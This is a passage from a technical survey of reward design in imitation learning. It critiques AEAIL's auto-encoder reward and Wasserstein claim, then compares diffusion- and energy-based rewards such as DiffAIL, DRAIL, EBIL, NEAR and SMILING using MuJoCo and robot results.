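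4. Compute r for the policy's pairs and use these rewards to improve the policy by reinforcement learning.

There is no margin because the reward cannot fall below zero. Raising a policy pair's error from 0 to 1 reduces its reward by 0.5, while raising the error from 9 to infinity reduces the reward by only 0.1. Likewise, reducing an expert pair's error from 100 to 99 raises its reward by only about 0.0001. Pairs that the auto-encoder rebuilds very badly therefore have little influence on its training, even when they come from the expert.

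The reward also depends on the units and the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that sums the squared differences but describe it as the mean squared error. On Humanoid, which has 376 state values and 17 action values, a difference of 0.1 in every value gives a sum of 3.93 and a reward of 0.20. Using the mean instead gives an error of 0.01 and a reward of 0.99. Multiplying one input's scale by 10 multiplies its part of the error by 100, so the choice of scaling affects how much each mistake lowers the reward.

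### The argument from CartPole

*Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Zhang et al., 2022) argues that a discriminator easily finds small differences between the expert and the agent, and so gives a sparse reward. It argues that an auto-encoder responds to "full-scale differences" because it has to rebuild the whole state-action pair, and so gives the agent denser feedback. The paper's example is CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Suppose the expert's and the agent's data differ only in a velocity, which is 1.9 in one and 2.0 in the other. A discriminator can separate them perfectly on that number alone and give one a high reward and the other almost none. According to the paper's argument, an auto-encoder would give them similar rewards because the difference of 0.1 is small.

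This conclusion does not follow from the reward formula, because 0.1 is the difference between two inputs, while each reward depends on the difference between an input and its reconstruction. Suppose the expert's velocity is 2.0 and the agent's is 1.9. If the auto-encoder turns both into 2.0, the agent's error is 0.01 and its reward is 0.99, as Zhang and colleagues intend. If it turns 1.9 into 5, the error is 9.61 and the reward is 0.09. The adversarial loss is lower for the second auto-encoder because it gives the agent a smaller reward. Only a limit on how fast the output can change with the input rules out the second auto-encoder.

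A classifier with the same kind of limit would also give similar rewards at 1.9 and 2.0. If the logit's slope is at most 1, the logits at these two points differ by at most 0.1. If the logit is 0 at 2.0, GAIL's reward is 0.69 there and at least 0.64 at 1.9.

In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the expert's states lie close to 0, the policy's lie close to 1, and a useful reward should favour a failure at 0.9 over one at 1.1. The most restricted auto-encoder possible ignores its input and always outputs the same number. Under AEAIL's loss, the best number is about −0.22, which is slightly beyond the expert's states on the side away from the policy's.

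| Reward | At 0.9 | At 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with an ideal discriminator | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| GAIL with the logit's slope limited to 1 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| AEAIL with a constant output | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| AEAIL with no limit on the auto-encoder | 0 | 0 |

The restricted auto-encoder and the restricted classifier favour the better of the two failures by almost the same amount. The unrestricted auto-encoder gives both failures zero reward. AEAIL's loss is linear in the reward r, so the best reward is always at one end of its range, like the ideal energy.

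An auto-encoder on Humanoid reconstructs 393 numbers, but the policy receives only one, as it does from a classifier, so the number of outputs does not help to explain an advantage either. Zhao and colleagues' point about richer targets concerns how the discriminator learns, and it applies to AEAIL too. With AEAIL's loss, each example pushes the network's outputs along its own vector of reconstruction errors, whereas an example given to a classifier pushes a single logit up or down. This may lead the two networks to learn different functions from the same demonstrations. A small auto-encoder most easily learns regularities that connect many inputs, such as how the angles of a walking robot's joints vary together, while a classifier most easily learns whichever feature separates the two datasets. The claim is therefore plausible if it is about which rewards are easy to learn, but only experiments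 can settle it.

Weighting all the inputs equally can also hide important errors. On Humanoid, actions make up 17 of the 393 numbers, so an action that is badly wrong in one joint may add little to the total error. The imbalance is worse in images. In a 64 × 64 pixel image, a block that covers 4 × 4 pixels takes up 0.4% of the area, so the auto-encoder can rebuild the image quite well without it. The robot arms in Żołna and colleagues' experiments had to lift blocks of this kind. Irrelevant features can make a classifier fail such a task if it relies on them, and they can also make an auto-encoder fail by taking up most of its capacity.

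Replacing the network also leaves the adversarial loop in place, so the reward still changes throughout training. Diwan and colleagues isolated this problem in AMP, an adversarial method for imitating motion recordings. When they stopped updating the policy but kept training the discriminator, its predictions still varied widely.

### How tight is the weight clipping?

Smoothness keeps the rewards for similar pairs similar, so the strength of AEAIL's argument depends on step 3 of its loop. Zhang and colleagues prove that clipping makes the reward Lipschitz-continuous.

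The reward is r = 1/(1 + u²), where u is the length of the reconstruction error vector. This curve is steepest at u = 0.58, where r falls by 0.65 per unit of u. If the auto-encoder's output changes by at most L per unit of change in its input, u changes by at most L + 1. The reward's slope with respect to the input is therefore at most 0.65 × (L + 1).

However, L can be very large. AEAIL's networks have layers of 100 units. A layer with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and every weight at 0.99 can stretch its input by a factor of 99, and two such layers in a row can stretch it by a factor of 9,801. With L = 9,801, a difference of 0.1 between two inputs could change u by 980, when a change from 0 to 3 is enough to lower the reward from 1 to 0.1. The clipping therefore limits how fast u can change, but too loosely to guarantee similar rewards for velocities of 1.9 and 2.0.

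Trained weights are rarely all at their maximum, and a layer of this size usually starts with weights of about 0.1 or less, so the clipping may seldom change anything. If AEAIL's reward is smooth in practice, the more likely causes are the narrow code, the size of the network and the limited number of updates between policy changes.

The default clipping limit in *Wasserstein GAN* is 0.01, at which a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs cannot stretch its input at all. That paper calls clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Gradients can vanish if the limit is too small, and weights can take a long time to reach a large one. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) confirmed the problem in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* by training 12-layer critics with limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In every case, the gradients either grew or shrank exponentially from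 layer to layer. On simple two-dimensional datasets, clipped critics trained to their optimum captured only the crudest features of the data. Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with the gradient penalty described in the previous section, which would be an obvious candidate for AEAIL too.

### Does AEAIL minimise a Wasserstein distance?

Zhang and colleagues state, as a corollary of their theorem, that training AEAIL minimises a Wasserstein distance between the expert's and the policy's state-action pairs. This would avoid the saturation of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but a Lipschitz-continuous reward is not enough to prove the corollary.

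The Wasserstein distance is a maximum over all functions with a slope of at most 1. If the slope limit is K, the result is K times the distance. AEAIL searches only the functions 1/(1 + E) that its auto-encoder can produce, and the maximum over this smaller set can be lower. *Wasserstein GAN* states that the best function must belong to the network's family for the search to recover the distance up to the factor K, and calls this "a pretty strong assumption".

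The condition fails for AEAIL whenever the distributions are far enough apart, because its reward always lies between 0 and 1. For example, if K is 1 and all the expert's data is at one point and all the policy's is at another, 10 units away, the Wasserstein distance is 10, but the difference in AEAIL's average rewards cannot exceed 1.

With limits on both the slope and the range, the natural comparison is the bounded-Lipschitz distance, the largest difference over all functions that satisfy both limits. If K is very large, a function can go from 0 to 1 over a tiny distance, so the slope limit hardly matters and the result is close to total variation. With clipping at 0.99, AEAIL's theory is therefore closer to the theory of energy-based GANs than to that of the Wasserstein distance.

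The form of the auto-encoder can also hide differences between the expert's data and the policy's. A linear auto-encoder without constant terms makes equally large errors on x and −x, because reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. If the expert's data consist of a velocity of +1 and the policy's of a velocity of −1, the Wasserstein distance between them is 2, but every auto-encoder of this type gives both the same reward, so the method could not distinguish running forwards from running backwards. AEAIL's networks are non-linear, which removes this exact symmetry, but the example shows that a zero loss does not by itself prove that the policy matches the expert.

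GAN theory describes how much a restricted discriminator can miss. According to *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017), a discriminator with p parameters cannot reliably distinguish a distribution from a fixed sample of roughly p/ε² points drawn from it, where ε is the smallest difference in score that counts. A policy could therefore score about as well as the expert under the discriminator while reproducing only a limited part of the expert's range of behavior. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that even single-neuron discriminators can be enough to ensure that the distance they measure between two distributions is zero only when the distributions are identical. A small non-zero distance is less informative, and the guarantee it gives about the bounded-Lipschitz distance weakens as the number of dimensions grows.

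The corollary's conclusion does hold approximately in some cases. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) designs discriminators whose distance tracks the Wasserstein distance, but each discriminator has to suit a particular family of generators, including mixtures of normal distributions and invertible neural networks. The state-action pairs of a neural policy in a physics simulator do not belong to any of these families.

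In general, the difference between the average rewards still gives a lower bound on the true distance. *Point Cloud GAN* (2018) points out that clipping always keeps the network Lipschitz, so its score never exceeds the true distance times K, whereas a gradient penalty doesn't guarantee this. A large difference therefore means that the policy is far from the expert, but a small one may mean either that the policy is close or that the auto-encoder has missed a difference.

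Missing small differences is partly an advantage when demonstrations are few, because an exact Wasserstein distance would also count the accidental gaps in a small set of demonstrations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the distance measured by a restricted network as a finite-resolution version of indistinguishability. The number of samples needed to estimate this distance depends on the number of parameters in the network, without the dependence on data dimension found in classical estimates.

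### Results with clean demonstrations

The main experiment compares AEAIL with four alternatives on MuJoCo locomotion tasks, using five training runs per task. The strongest alternative on clean data used a classifier trained for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL also uses. Zhang and colleagues report an overall scaled return of 0.921 for AEAIL, 11.0% higher than the classifier's 0.83.

The largest reported difference was on Humanoid, where AEAIL's average return of 4,717 was 45% higher than the classifier's 3,257. AEAIL did not come first on Hopper or HalfCheetah, although it reached 97.8% and 91.7% of the expert's return. Its lead generally increased with the number of state and action dimensions.

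Zhang and colleagues take AEAIL's larger lead in high dimensions as evidence that reconstructing the whole state-action pair helps most when there is more to reconstruct. But a classifier also has more ways to separate two datasets when it has more inputs. Orsini and colleagues' regularisers also helped on Humanoid but hardly on the smaller bodies, so an auto-encoder that acted only as a regulariser would produce much the same pattern. The Wasserstein corollary explains this pattern poorly, since the theoretical guarantee weakens in high dimensions.

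The range of the reward may also contribute. AEAIL's reward is positive at every step, so it rewards staying upright, and it never exceeds 1. In Wang's comparison of formulas, D, which has the same range, succeeded on tasks where ℓ and log D failed. The range could explain part of AEAIL's lead over alternatives whose reward can be negative, but not its lead on Swimmer, where a snake-like body moves through a fluid and every episode runs to the time limit.

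Two variants of AEAIL help identify the cause. One keeps the auto-encoder but trains it with an objective based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The other uses a variational auto-encoder, which turns each input into a probability distribution over codes and rebuilds the input from a code sampled from that distribution. The variants' scaled returns in the table are calculated from their reported percentage gains.

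| Method | Overall scaled return | Gain over the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, Jensen-Shannon | 0.83 | – |
| AEAIL | 0.921 | 11.0% |
| AEAIL, Jensen-Shannon | about 0.917 | 10.5% |
| AEAIL, variational auto-encoder | about 0.893 | 7.6% |

Changing the divergence lowered AEAIL's performance by about 0.004, which is negligible with five runs per task. Replacing the classifier with an auto-encoder while keeping the same divergence raised performance by almost 0.09. These results support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the encoding and decoding, rather than the Wasserstein distance, produced the improvement. The results also mean that AEAIL's success does not depend on the faulty corollary.

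AEAIL's reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the Jensen-Shannon variant can use it in GAIL's loss in place of the classifier's probability D. If D = 1/(1 + E), where E is the reconstruction error, the logit is −log E. In the ideal case, E is then ρ_policy/ρ_expert, the inverse of the density ratio that an ordinary discriminator estimates. An error of 1 means that the policy and the expert visit the pair equally often, and an error of 9 means that the policy visits it nine times as often as the expert. With unlimited capacity and data, the auto-encoder and the classifier would contain the same information, so the difference of almost 0.09 must come from how real networks learn, and possibly from tuning.

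Zhang and colleagues also found that performance fell when the auto-encoder was too large. This is consistent with the copying problem, since a large auto-encoder can rebuild unfamiliar pairs almost as well as the expert's. The adversarial loss works against copying, but a larger network is also better at separating the two datasets by small details, which AEAIL is meant to avoid. Either way, the user has to find a suitable size without a true return to guide the search.

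Zhang and colleagues also compared AEAIL with two stronger methods, DAC and ValueDICE, using three training runs for each method. DAC is the off-policy method with absorbing states. ValueDICE trains a value function directly from the demonstrations and stored experience, without a separate reward. Zhang and colleagues report that AEAIL performed better overall, whether the agent received the state as numbers or as images. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because three runs are few for adversarial methods, whose results often differ considerably between runs.

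The reported gains changed between versions of the paper. Zhang and colleagues' project page still lists the first version's figure for clean demonstrations, a 16.4% gain over FAIRL, the best competing method. The final paper reports an 11.0% gain over the Jensen-Shannon classifier. This comparison is more useful because FAIRL's exponential formula can cause problems unrelated to reconstruction. The reported gains are much larger on noisy demonstrations, where Zhang and colleagues credit the auto-encoder with filtering out the noise.

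## Rewards from denoising and from fixed models of the expert

AEAIL replaces the classifier with an auto-encoder but still retrains it against each new policy. Some later methods keep the adversarial training and replace the auto-encoder with a diffusion model. Others learn a model of the expert once, freeze it, and train the policy on the resulting reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

### From reconstruction to denoising

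A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise. Training takes a sample x, draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases, so later steps contain more noise. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts ε. The denoising loss is the squared difference between ε and the prediction. Most of the methods below use only this loss, as a score for how much a sample resembles the training data. They don't generate samples, as image generators do by starting from pure noise and removing it little by little.

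The denoising loss is a rescaled reconstruction error. Subtracting the predicted noise from xₜ gives an estimate of x, and the squared error of that estimate is the denoising loss multiplied by (1 − aₜ)/aₜ. The main difference from an auto-encoder is that the input is corrupted, so the network cannot do well by copying it and has to learn what typical samples look like.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the expert's states lie around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy fails at 0.9 and 1.1. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, an ideal denoiser for the expert's states has an average loss of 0.0015 at 0, 3.0 at 0.9 and 4.5 at 1.1. The loss ranks the two failures correctly, even though the denoiser uses none of the policy's data.

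### DiffAIL: one loss as a probability

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, put the denoising loss L directly into GAIL's objective. Their discriminator is

D(s,a) = e^(−L(s,a))

and the reward is −log(1 − D), averaged over all the noise levels. A loss of 0.69 gives D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69, and a loss of 3 gives a reward of 0.05.

Without adversarial training, a denoiser would make its loss L on expert data as small as possible. At the optimum of GAIL's objective, L would equal log(1 + ρ_policy/ρ_expert), which is 0.69 everywhere once the policy matches the expert. The network generally cannot reach GAIL's optimum exactly, because it sees only the noisy sample. As with AEAIL, any advantage over a classifier has to come from what real networks learn easily.

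The main experiment used one 1,000-step expert trajectory and five training runs per task. The table gives average returns at the best point in training. CFIL, the strongest baseline, estimates the density ratio with explicit probability models.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | ValueDICE | CFIL | DiffAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,402 | 2,376 | 2,916 | 2,455 | 3,235 | 3,382 |
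| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 2,782 | 4,383 | 4,735 | 4,977 | 5,362 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 2,942 | 4,530 | 3,782 | 4,222 | 5,143 |
| Walker2d | 6,717 | 1,091 | 1,943 | 4,607 | 5,040 | 6,292 |

DiffAIL came first on every task. Its returns on HalfCheetah and Ant exceed the expert's, so it did not match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Its lead over GAIL on Walker2d probably overstates the benefit of denoising, because Ho and Ermon's own GAIL reached 73% of an equally good expert's performance there from about 200 recorded pairs, while the GAIL in this comparison reached only 29% from 1,000. The comparison with CFIL is more informative, and DiffAIL beat it by 5% to 25%.

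Wang and colleagues also trained discriminators on four trajectories and tested them on 36 others from the same expert. DiffAIL's discriminator gave 93–99% of the new state-action pairs a D of at least 0.5, compared with 82–91% for GAIL's. This suggests that DiffAIL's memorised the demonstrations less, although a discriminator that output 1 for everything would score 100%. The correlation between the learned return and the true return is more persuasive. It was at least 0.97 on all four tasks for DiffAIL, but 0.97, 0.92, 0.54 and −0.89 for GAIL.

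### DRAIL and DIFO: comparing two losses

DiffAIL treats a loss of 0.69 as the dividing line for every sample, but some expert behaviour is harder to denoise than the rest. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid this by giving the network a label as an extra input. Their method, DRAIL, computes the denoising loss once with the label "expert" and once with the label "agent", and takes the difference:

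D(s,a) = σ(L_agent − L_expert)

A pair that is hard to denoise under both labels no longer counts as unlike the expert. If the loss is 0.2 with the expert label and 1.2 with the agent label, D is σ(1), or 0.73. *Stack more levels* (2026), which uses DRAIL to make game-playing agents more human-like, gives its reward as log D − log(1 − D). This is AIRL's formula, and because D is a sigmoid, it simplifies to L_agent − L_expert.

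*Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (DRAIL) reports better results than earlier methods in navigation, manipulation and locomotion, and its maps of the learned reward are smoother than GAIL's. DRAIL also needed fewer demonstrations than its competitors. Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, adapted DRAIL to state transitions for a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. Judging by eye, they found its motions generally closer to the demonstrations than those from a standard discriminator.

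In *Stack more levels*, agents playing Mario first learned a style, such as collecting coins, from a hand-designed reward. They then trained on the sum of that reward and DRAIL's, using 50 human trajectories for each style. DRAIL's reward had a weight between 1.2 and 2.9, chosen to best match human actions. It was added because an agent can play competently and in a distinct style but still play unlike a human.

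DIFO, from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation*, applies the same comparison when the demonstrations contain no actions. The network receives the current state s and denoises the next state s′, so its loss measures whether the expert would have moved from s to s′:

D(s,s′) = σ(λ · (L_agent − L_expert))

The constant λ sets how sharply D responds. Besides the classification loss, DIFO minimises the ordinary denoising loss on expert transitions, so that the network remains a usable model of the expert. Its reward is GAIL's, −log(1 − D). (The paper prints log(1 − D), which would reward the agent for being unlike the expert under its own definition of D.)

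Huang and colleagues tested DIFO on eight tasks with five training runs each. The demonstrations ranged from 100 transitions for closing a drawer to 36,000 for steering a point through a maze. They compared DIFO with behavioral cloning, which had access to the true actions, and with seven methods that learn from states alone, including state-only versions of GAIL and AIRL. DIFO matched or beat the best baseline on every task.

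The clearest gap appeared in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal. Reducing the demonstrations from 200 to 50 lowered DIFO's success rate from about 80% to 70%. The best baseline at 200 demonstrations, an adversarial method that uses the Wasserstein distance, fell to 20% with 50. With 25 demonstrations, DIFO succeeded about 20% of the time and the baselines almost never did.

Huang and colleagues kept the adversarial training because, they argue, a policy can exploit a frozen diffusion model by finding states that give a low denoising loss but look nothing like the expert's. That risk was accepted in several earlier methods in return for a fixed reward.

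### RED: has the expert ever done this?

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, built a fixed reward, RED, from two networks. The target network keeps its random initial weights. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on expert state-action pairs, and nothing trains it anywhere else. Its error is therefore usually small on pairs like the expert's and larger elsewhere. The reward is

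r(s,a) = e^(−c · error)

where the designer chooses c so that most expert pairs receive a reward close to 1.

The predictor estimates the support of the expert's behaviour, which is the set of pairs that the expert visits. In the idealised theory, the predictor's error is zero everywhere on the support, but it can also be zero at some points outside it. Using many random outputs makes this less likely, because the error would have to be zero on every output at the same point. A sufficiently good optimiser could also recover the target network exactly, which would make the error zero everywhere, but this did not happen in the experiments.

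Knowing the support is less informative than knowing how often the expert takes each action. In the two-action example, the expert sometimes chooses B, so both actions are in the support and earn about 1. If B is a mistake, RED's reward does almost nothing to discourage it. In practice, the predictor may fit the more common action better, which would restore some preference for A. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who acts partly at random could produce a flat reward, but they argue that this would require unlimited data, and that cloning would succeed anyway with that much data.

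They reported results comparable to or better than those of adversarial methods, but *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) later found that RED's performance suffers when expert data are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that RED may struggle when the initial policy is far from the expert, and proposes modelling the agent's behaviour as well as the expert's.

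### EBIL: a fixed energy

Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, estimate how common each pair is in the expert's data. Their method, EBIL, models the expert's normalised occupancy measure as e^(−E(s,a))/Z, where E is the energy and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z is usually intractable, but denoising avoids it. Training adds normal noise with variance σ² to an expert pair x, giving y, and adjusts the energy network to minimise

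‖x − y + σ² · ∇E(y)‖²

The gradient ∇E points in the direction of fastest energy increase, so a step of −σ²∇E(y) should lead from the noisy pair back towards the clean one. Z does not depend on y, so it does not affect the gradient. The reward is −E, possibly rescaled, and stays fixed while the policy trains.

In theory, maximising this reward plus the policy's entropy minimises an upper bound on the KL divergence from the policy to the expert. As with AIRL's recovered reward, dropping the entropy term can correct rare random mistakes, but it also removes rare actions that the expert chose deliberately.

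Liu and colleagues tested EBIL on four trajectories from deliberately sub-optimal experts. The table gives average final returns.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | RED | EBIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1,515 | 179 | 300 | 140 | 472 |
| Hopper | 1,407 | 28 | 1,673 | 641 | 1,041 |
| Walker2d | 2,637 | 312 | 329 | 641 | 2,335 |
| Swimmer | 122 | 6 | 24 | −4 | 58 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 6,129 | 139 | 327 | 6,400 | 8,988 |

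EBIL beat GAIL on every task except Hopper. With four trajectories from optimal experts, however, GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL all beat EBIL on the two locomotion tasks tested. They scored at least 3,118 on Hopper and 3,987 on Walker2d, while EBIL scored 2,402 and 3,027. On LunarLander, a simpler landing task, EBIL scored 238, close to the expert's 255, and all three adversarial methods had negative scores.

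Liu and colleagues' results support the claim that a fixed reward makes training steadier, but they are weaker evidence that it withstands poor demonstrations better, because the two experiments selected policies differently. They reported the final policy for the sub-optimal demonstrations and the best saved version for the optimal ones. GAIL sometimes did well during training and then deteriorated, so reporting the final policy penalises its instability, which reporting the best saved version largely hides.

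EBIL's reward can also be nearly flat in regions the expert rarely visits, as a saturated classifier's is. Liu and colleagues found that a policy could learn better from a half-trained energy network than from a fully trained one, because the half-trained network gave a smoother reward.

### NEAR: from blurred to sharp

Diwan and colleagues' method, NEAR, learns energies for a series of noise levels instead of stopping training early. It computes energy from state transitions and reverses the sign, so that higher energy means closer to the expert. Wide noise spreads the expert's data over a large region, which produces a reward that can guide a poor policy from far away. Narrow noise describes the expert more precisely but leaves the energy poorly defined away from the expert's data.

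The one-dimensional example shows why neither a large nor a small noise level is enough alone. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the log density of the noisy expert data is 0.77 higher at 0.9 than at 1.1, which is enough to guide the learner. But it is only 0.02 higher at 0 than at 0.1, so it hardly distinguishes a perfect imitation from a slightly wrong one. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between 0 and 0.1 rises to 0.50, but practically no noisy training samples reach 0.9, so the network's output there is unreliable.

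NEAR therefore starts with the widest noise and moves to a narrower level once the policy's return has improved by a set percentage. If the return falls too much, NEAR goes back to the wider level. This procedure, called annealing, never changes the individual energy functions, but it changes the policy's reward at each switch.

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP (adversarial motion priors) on a simulated humanoid, with five training runs per motion. Pose error measures the difference between the humanoid's body positions and those in the recording, after adjusting for timing. The last column shows which method came closer to the expert's smoothness of movement.

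| Motion | Recorded clips | NEAR pose error | AMP pose error | Closer in smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 | NEAR |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 | NEAR |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 | NEAR |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | AMP |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 | NEAR |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | AMP |

NEAR and AMP were about equal on walking and running, but AMP had clearly lower pose errors when only one clip was available. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to NEAR's network having to model the expert's whole distribution, which is harder than separating two sets of data, as AMP's network does.

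Annealing had little effect on walking and running compared with keeping one noise level. On the crane pose it reduced the average error from 1.38 to 0.94, but the results without annealing varied widely between runs. The return often dropped when NEAR switched to a narrower noise level, because some of the policy's behaviour then fell outside where the new energy was well defined. Adding a fixed task reward made training more predictable.

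### What a policy can do to a frozen reward

Huang and colleagues tested their warning about frozen models. They trained a version of DIFO's diffusion model on expert transitions alone, froze it, and used the negative denoising loss as the reward. This version learned poorly on most tasks, with the exception of closing a drawer. Removing only the classification loss from DIFO also made learning fail, while removing only the ordinary denoising loss reduced performance slightly. A negative reward can encourage the agent to end the episode, but all but one of the tasks had episodes of fixed length, so this cannot explain most of the failures.

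A frozen reward can fail in regions without expert data, where the network may happen to output a high score that nothing later corrects. An adversarial discriminator trains on the policy's own data, so it lowers the score soon after the policy starts visiting those regions.

The policy can also spend too long in states that really are typical of the expert. Suppose the expert passes through ten states in 11 steps, staying two steps in the first and one in each of the others. If the reward is the log of the fraction of steps the expert spends in a state, it is −1.70 in the first state and −2.40 elsewhere. The expert's route averages −2.27 per step, so an agent that stays in the first state for all 11 steps earns more than the expert. RED's reward would be about 1 in every state, so staying put would earn the same return as finishing the route. AIRL's reward would be very high in states the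 policy rarely visited, so the policy would move on to them.

Liu and colleagues encountered this problem in a task where a point had to follow a two-dimensional path. When trained on EBIL's fixed reward for states, the agent tended to move back and forth near the start, so they had to add a reward for exploring along one axis. An entropy bonus on actions does not fix the problem in general, because it does not measure how widely the policy spreads its time over states.

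### SMILING: freezing one half

SMILING, from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, keeps the model of the expert fixed but also models the learner. It first trains a diffusion model on the expert's states. In each round it trains another on the states visited by all earlier policies, then runs reinforcement learning with the reward

r(s) = L_learner(s) − L_expert(s)

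where the L's are the two models' denoising losses. This has the same form as DRAIL's reward, but each model learns only to denoise its own data, and no network learns to classify. If the agent idles in one state, the learner's model becomes very good at denoising that state, L_learner falls, and the reward falls with it.

A diffusion model's noise prediction also gives an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. SMILING's objective is the average squared difference between the learner's score and the expert's. Wu and colleagues prove that when either the learner's or the expert's return varies little between episodes, the shortfall from limited expert data is of order H·log|G|/N. Here H is the episode length, N is the number of expert samples and |G| is the number of candidate score functions. Earlier bounds for comparable methods were of order H·√(log|G|/N).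 If log|G|/N is 0.01, the new term is 0.01H and the earlier one is 0.1H.

Given five state-only demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, SMILING beat DAC, cloning, DiffAIL and IQ-Learn (which has no discriminator) on five of six control tasks. SMILING and DAC used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network architecture, so comparing them is a fair test of the reward. On the task where a two-legged "cheetah" must run, DAC learned faster at first but oscillated after two million steps, and SMILING overtook it. DiffAIL's weights diverged to infinity on all four humanoid tasks, so its good results on standard MuJoCo tasks do not guarantee stability elsewhere.

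Wu and colleagues also removed the non-linear parts of both networks on the cheetah task. DAC's performance dropped noticeably, while SMILING's was less affected. A linear classifier can only divide the states with a flat boundary, but the difference between two linear denoisers' squared errors is quadratic, so it can also pick out a region around the expert's states.

SMILING only partly removes the problem of a changing reward, and it takes more computation. It averages each reward over 500 random noise samples and has to refit the learner's model as training produces new policies.

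### PWIL: choosing the distance by hand

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) introduces PWIL, which derives rewards directly from the Wasserstein distance instead of training a reward network. PWIL matches the agent's state-action pairs with the expert's and gives higher rewards when the matched pairs are closer together.

The matching can use each expert visit only once, so an agent that stays in one state would run out of nearby visits to match. The reward still reflects distance far from the expert, so it does not saturate. The weakness is that the distance is chosen by hand. For joint angles and velocities, a suitable scaling may be enough, but in images the background can affect the distance more than the object that matters, as it can with an auto-encoder's error.

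Dadashi and colleagues report that PWIL recovered expert behaviour on a range of MuJoCo tasks with little tuning, few demonstrations and few interactions with the environment. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, which tests imitation more directly than the return does.

### Rewards inside diffusion policies

Many recent robot policies are themselves diffusion models. They start with a random action and denoise it in several steps, using the current state as a guide, and they learn by cloning. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, show that such a policy can also supply a reward. Their method, EnergyFlow, assumes that the expert chooses actions with probability

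π_expert(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

where Q is the total future reward after the action, including an entropy bonus, and α sets how random the expert is. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the action removes Z(s). The direction in which the policy denoises an action is therefore also the direction in which Q increases.

An ordinary diffusion policy outputs this direction as a list of numbers, and the directions for different actions may be inconsistent. They could imply that action A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. EnergyFlow rules out such cycles because its network outputs a single number, the energy, and the direction is the gradient of that energy.

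The energy equals −Q/α plus an unknown number that depends on the state, so it can be used to rank the actions available in one state but not to compare states. In the two-action example, the expert chooses A four times as often as B, so the energy implies that A is better by α·log 4, or 1.39α, regardless of how good the state is.

This limitation matters when the energy is used as a reward. Ji and colleagues trained new agents on two simulated robot tasks for 200,000 steps. With the raw negative energy as the reward, performance soon levelled off, which they attribute to agents staying in common states instead of making progress. They then subtracted the average reward of 16 random actions in the same state. Success rates with this "centred" reward were close to those with a detailed hand-designed reward, and adding a sparse reward for completing the task worked best.

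Ji and colleagues attribute the gain to the centred reward's dependence on transitions between states, but their formula contains no next state. A simpler explanation is that the subtraction removes the arbitrary number attached to each state. The centred reward is still higher in states where random actions look much worse than the expert's, so the method only partly solves the problem of comparing states.

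They also tested EBIL and NEAR on five robot manipulation tasks, where EBIL averaged a 62% success rate and NEAR averaged 67%. An ordinary diffusion policy trained by cloning reached 91%, and EnergyFlow used directly as a policy reached 94%. On these tasks, a fixed reward followed by reinforcement learning did much worse than direct cloning with a strong model.

### Comparing the rewards

A designer can plot a frozen reward before training, check it on held-out demonstrations and reuse it for another agent. It also gives the critic a steady target to predict. However, its errors are permanent, and a policy that maximises the reward is likely to exploit them. Adversarial training corrects errors in the states the policy visits, but it changes the reward throughout training.

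In the experiments, retraining the reward works better when experts are good and demonstrations are scarce, as in NEAR's single-clip tests and EBIL's results on Hopper and Walker2d. The evidence for fixed rewards is mainly that they make training steadier. SMILING also updates its reward, but it fits a denoiser to the learner's data instead of training a classifier, and its results suggest that much of the instability comes from training the classifier.

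The table describes the usual output when the policy is far from the expert's data.

| Reward | What is learned | Does it change during policy training? | Output far from expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, FAIRL, DAIL | Classifier | Yes | Near zero |
| AIRL, log D | Classifier | Yes | Strongly negative |
| AEAIL | Auto-encoder, trained against the policy | Yes | Near zero |
| DiffAIL | Diffusion model, trained against the policy | Yes | Near zero |
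| DRAIL | Diffusion model with expert and agent labels | Yes | Negative |
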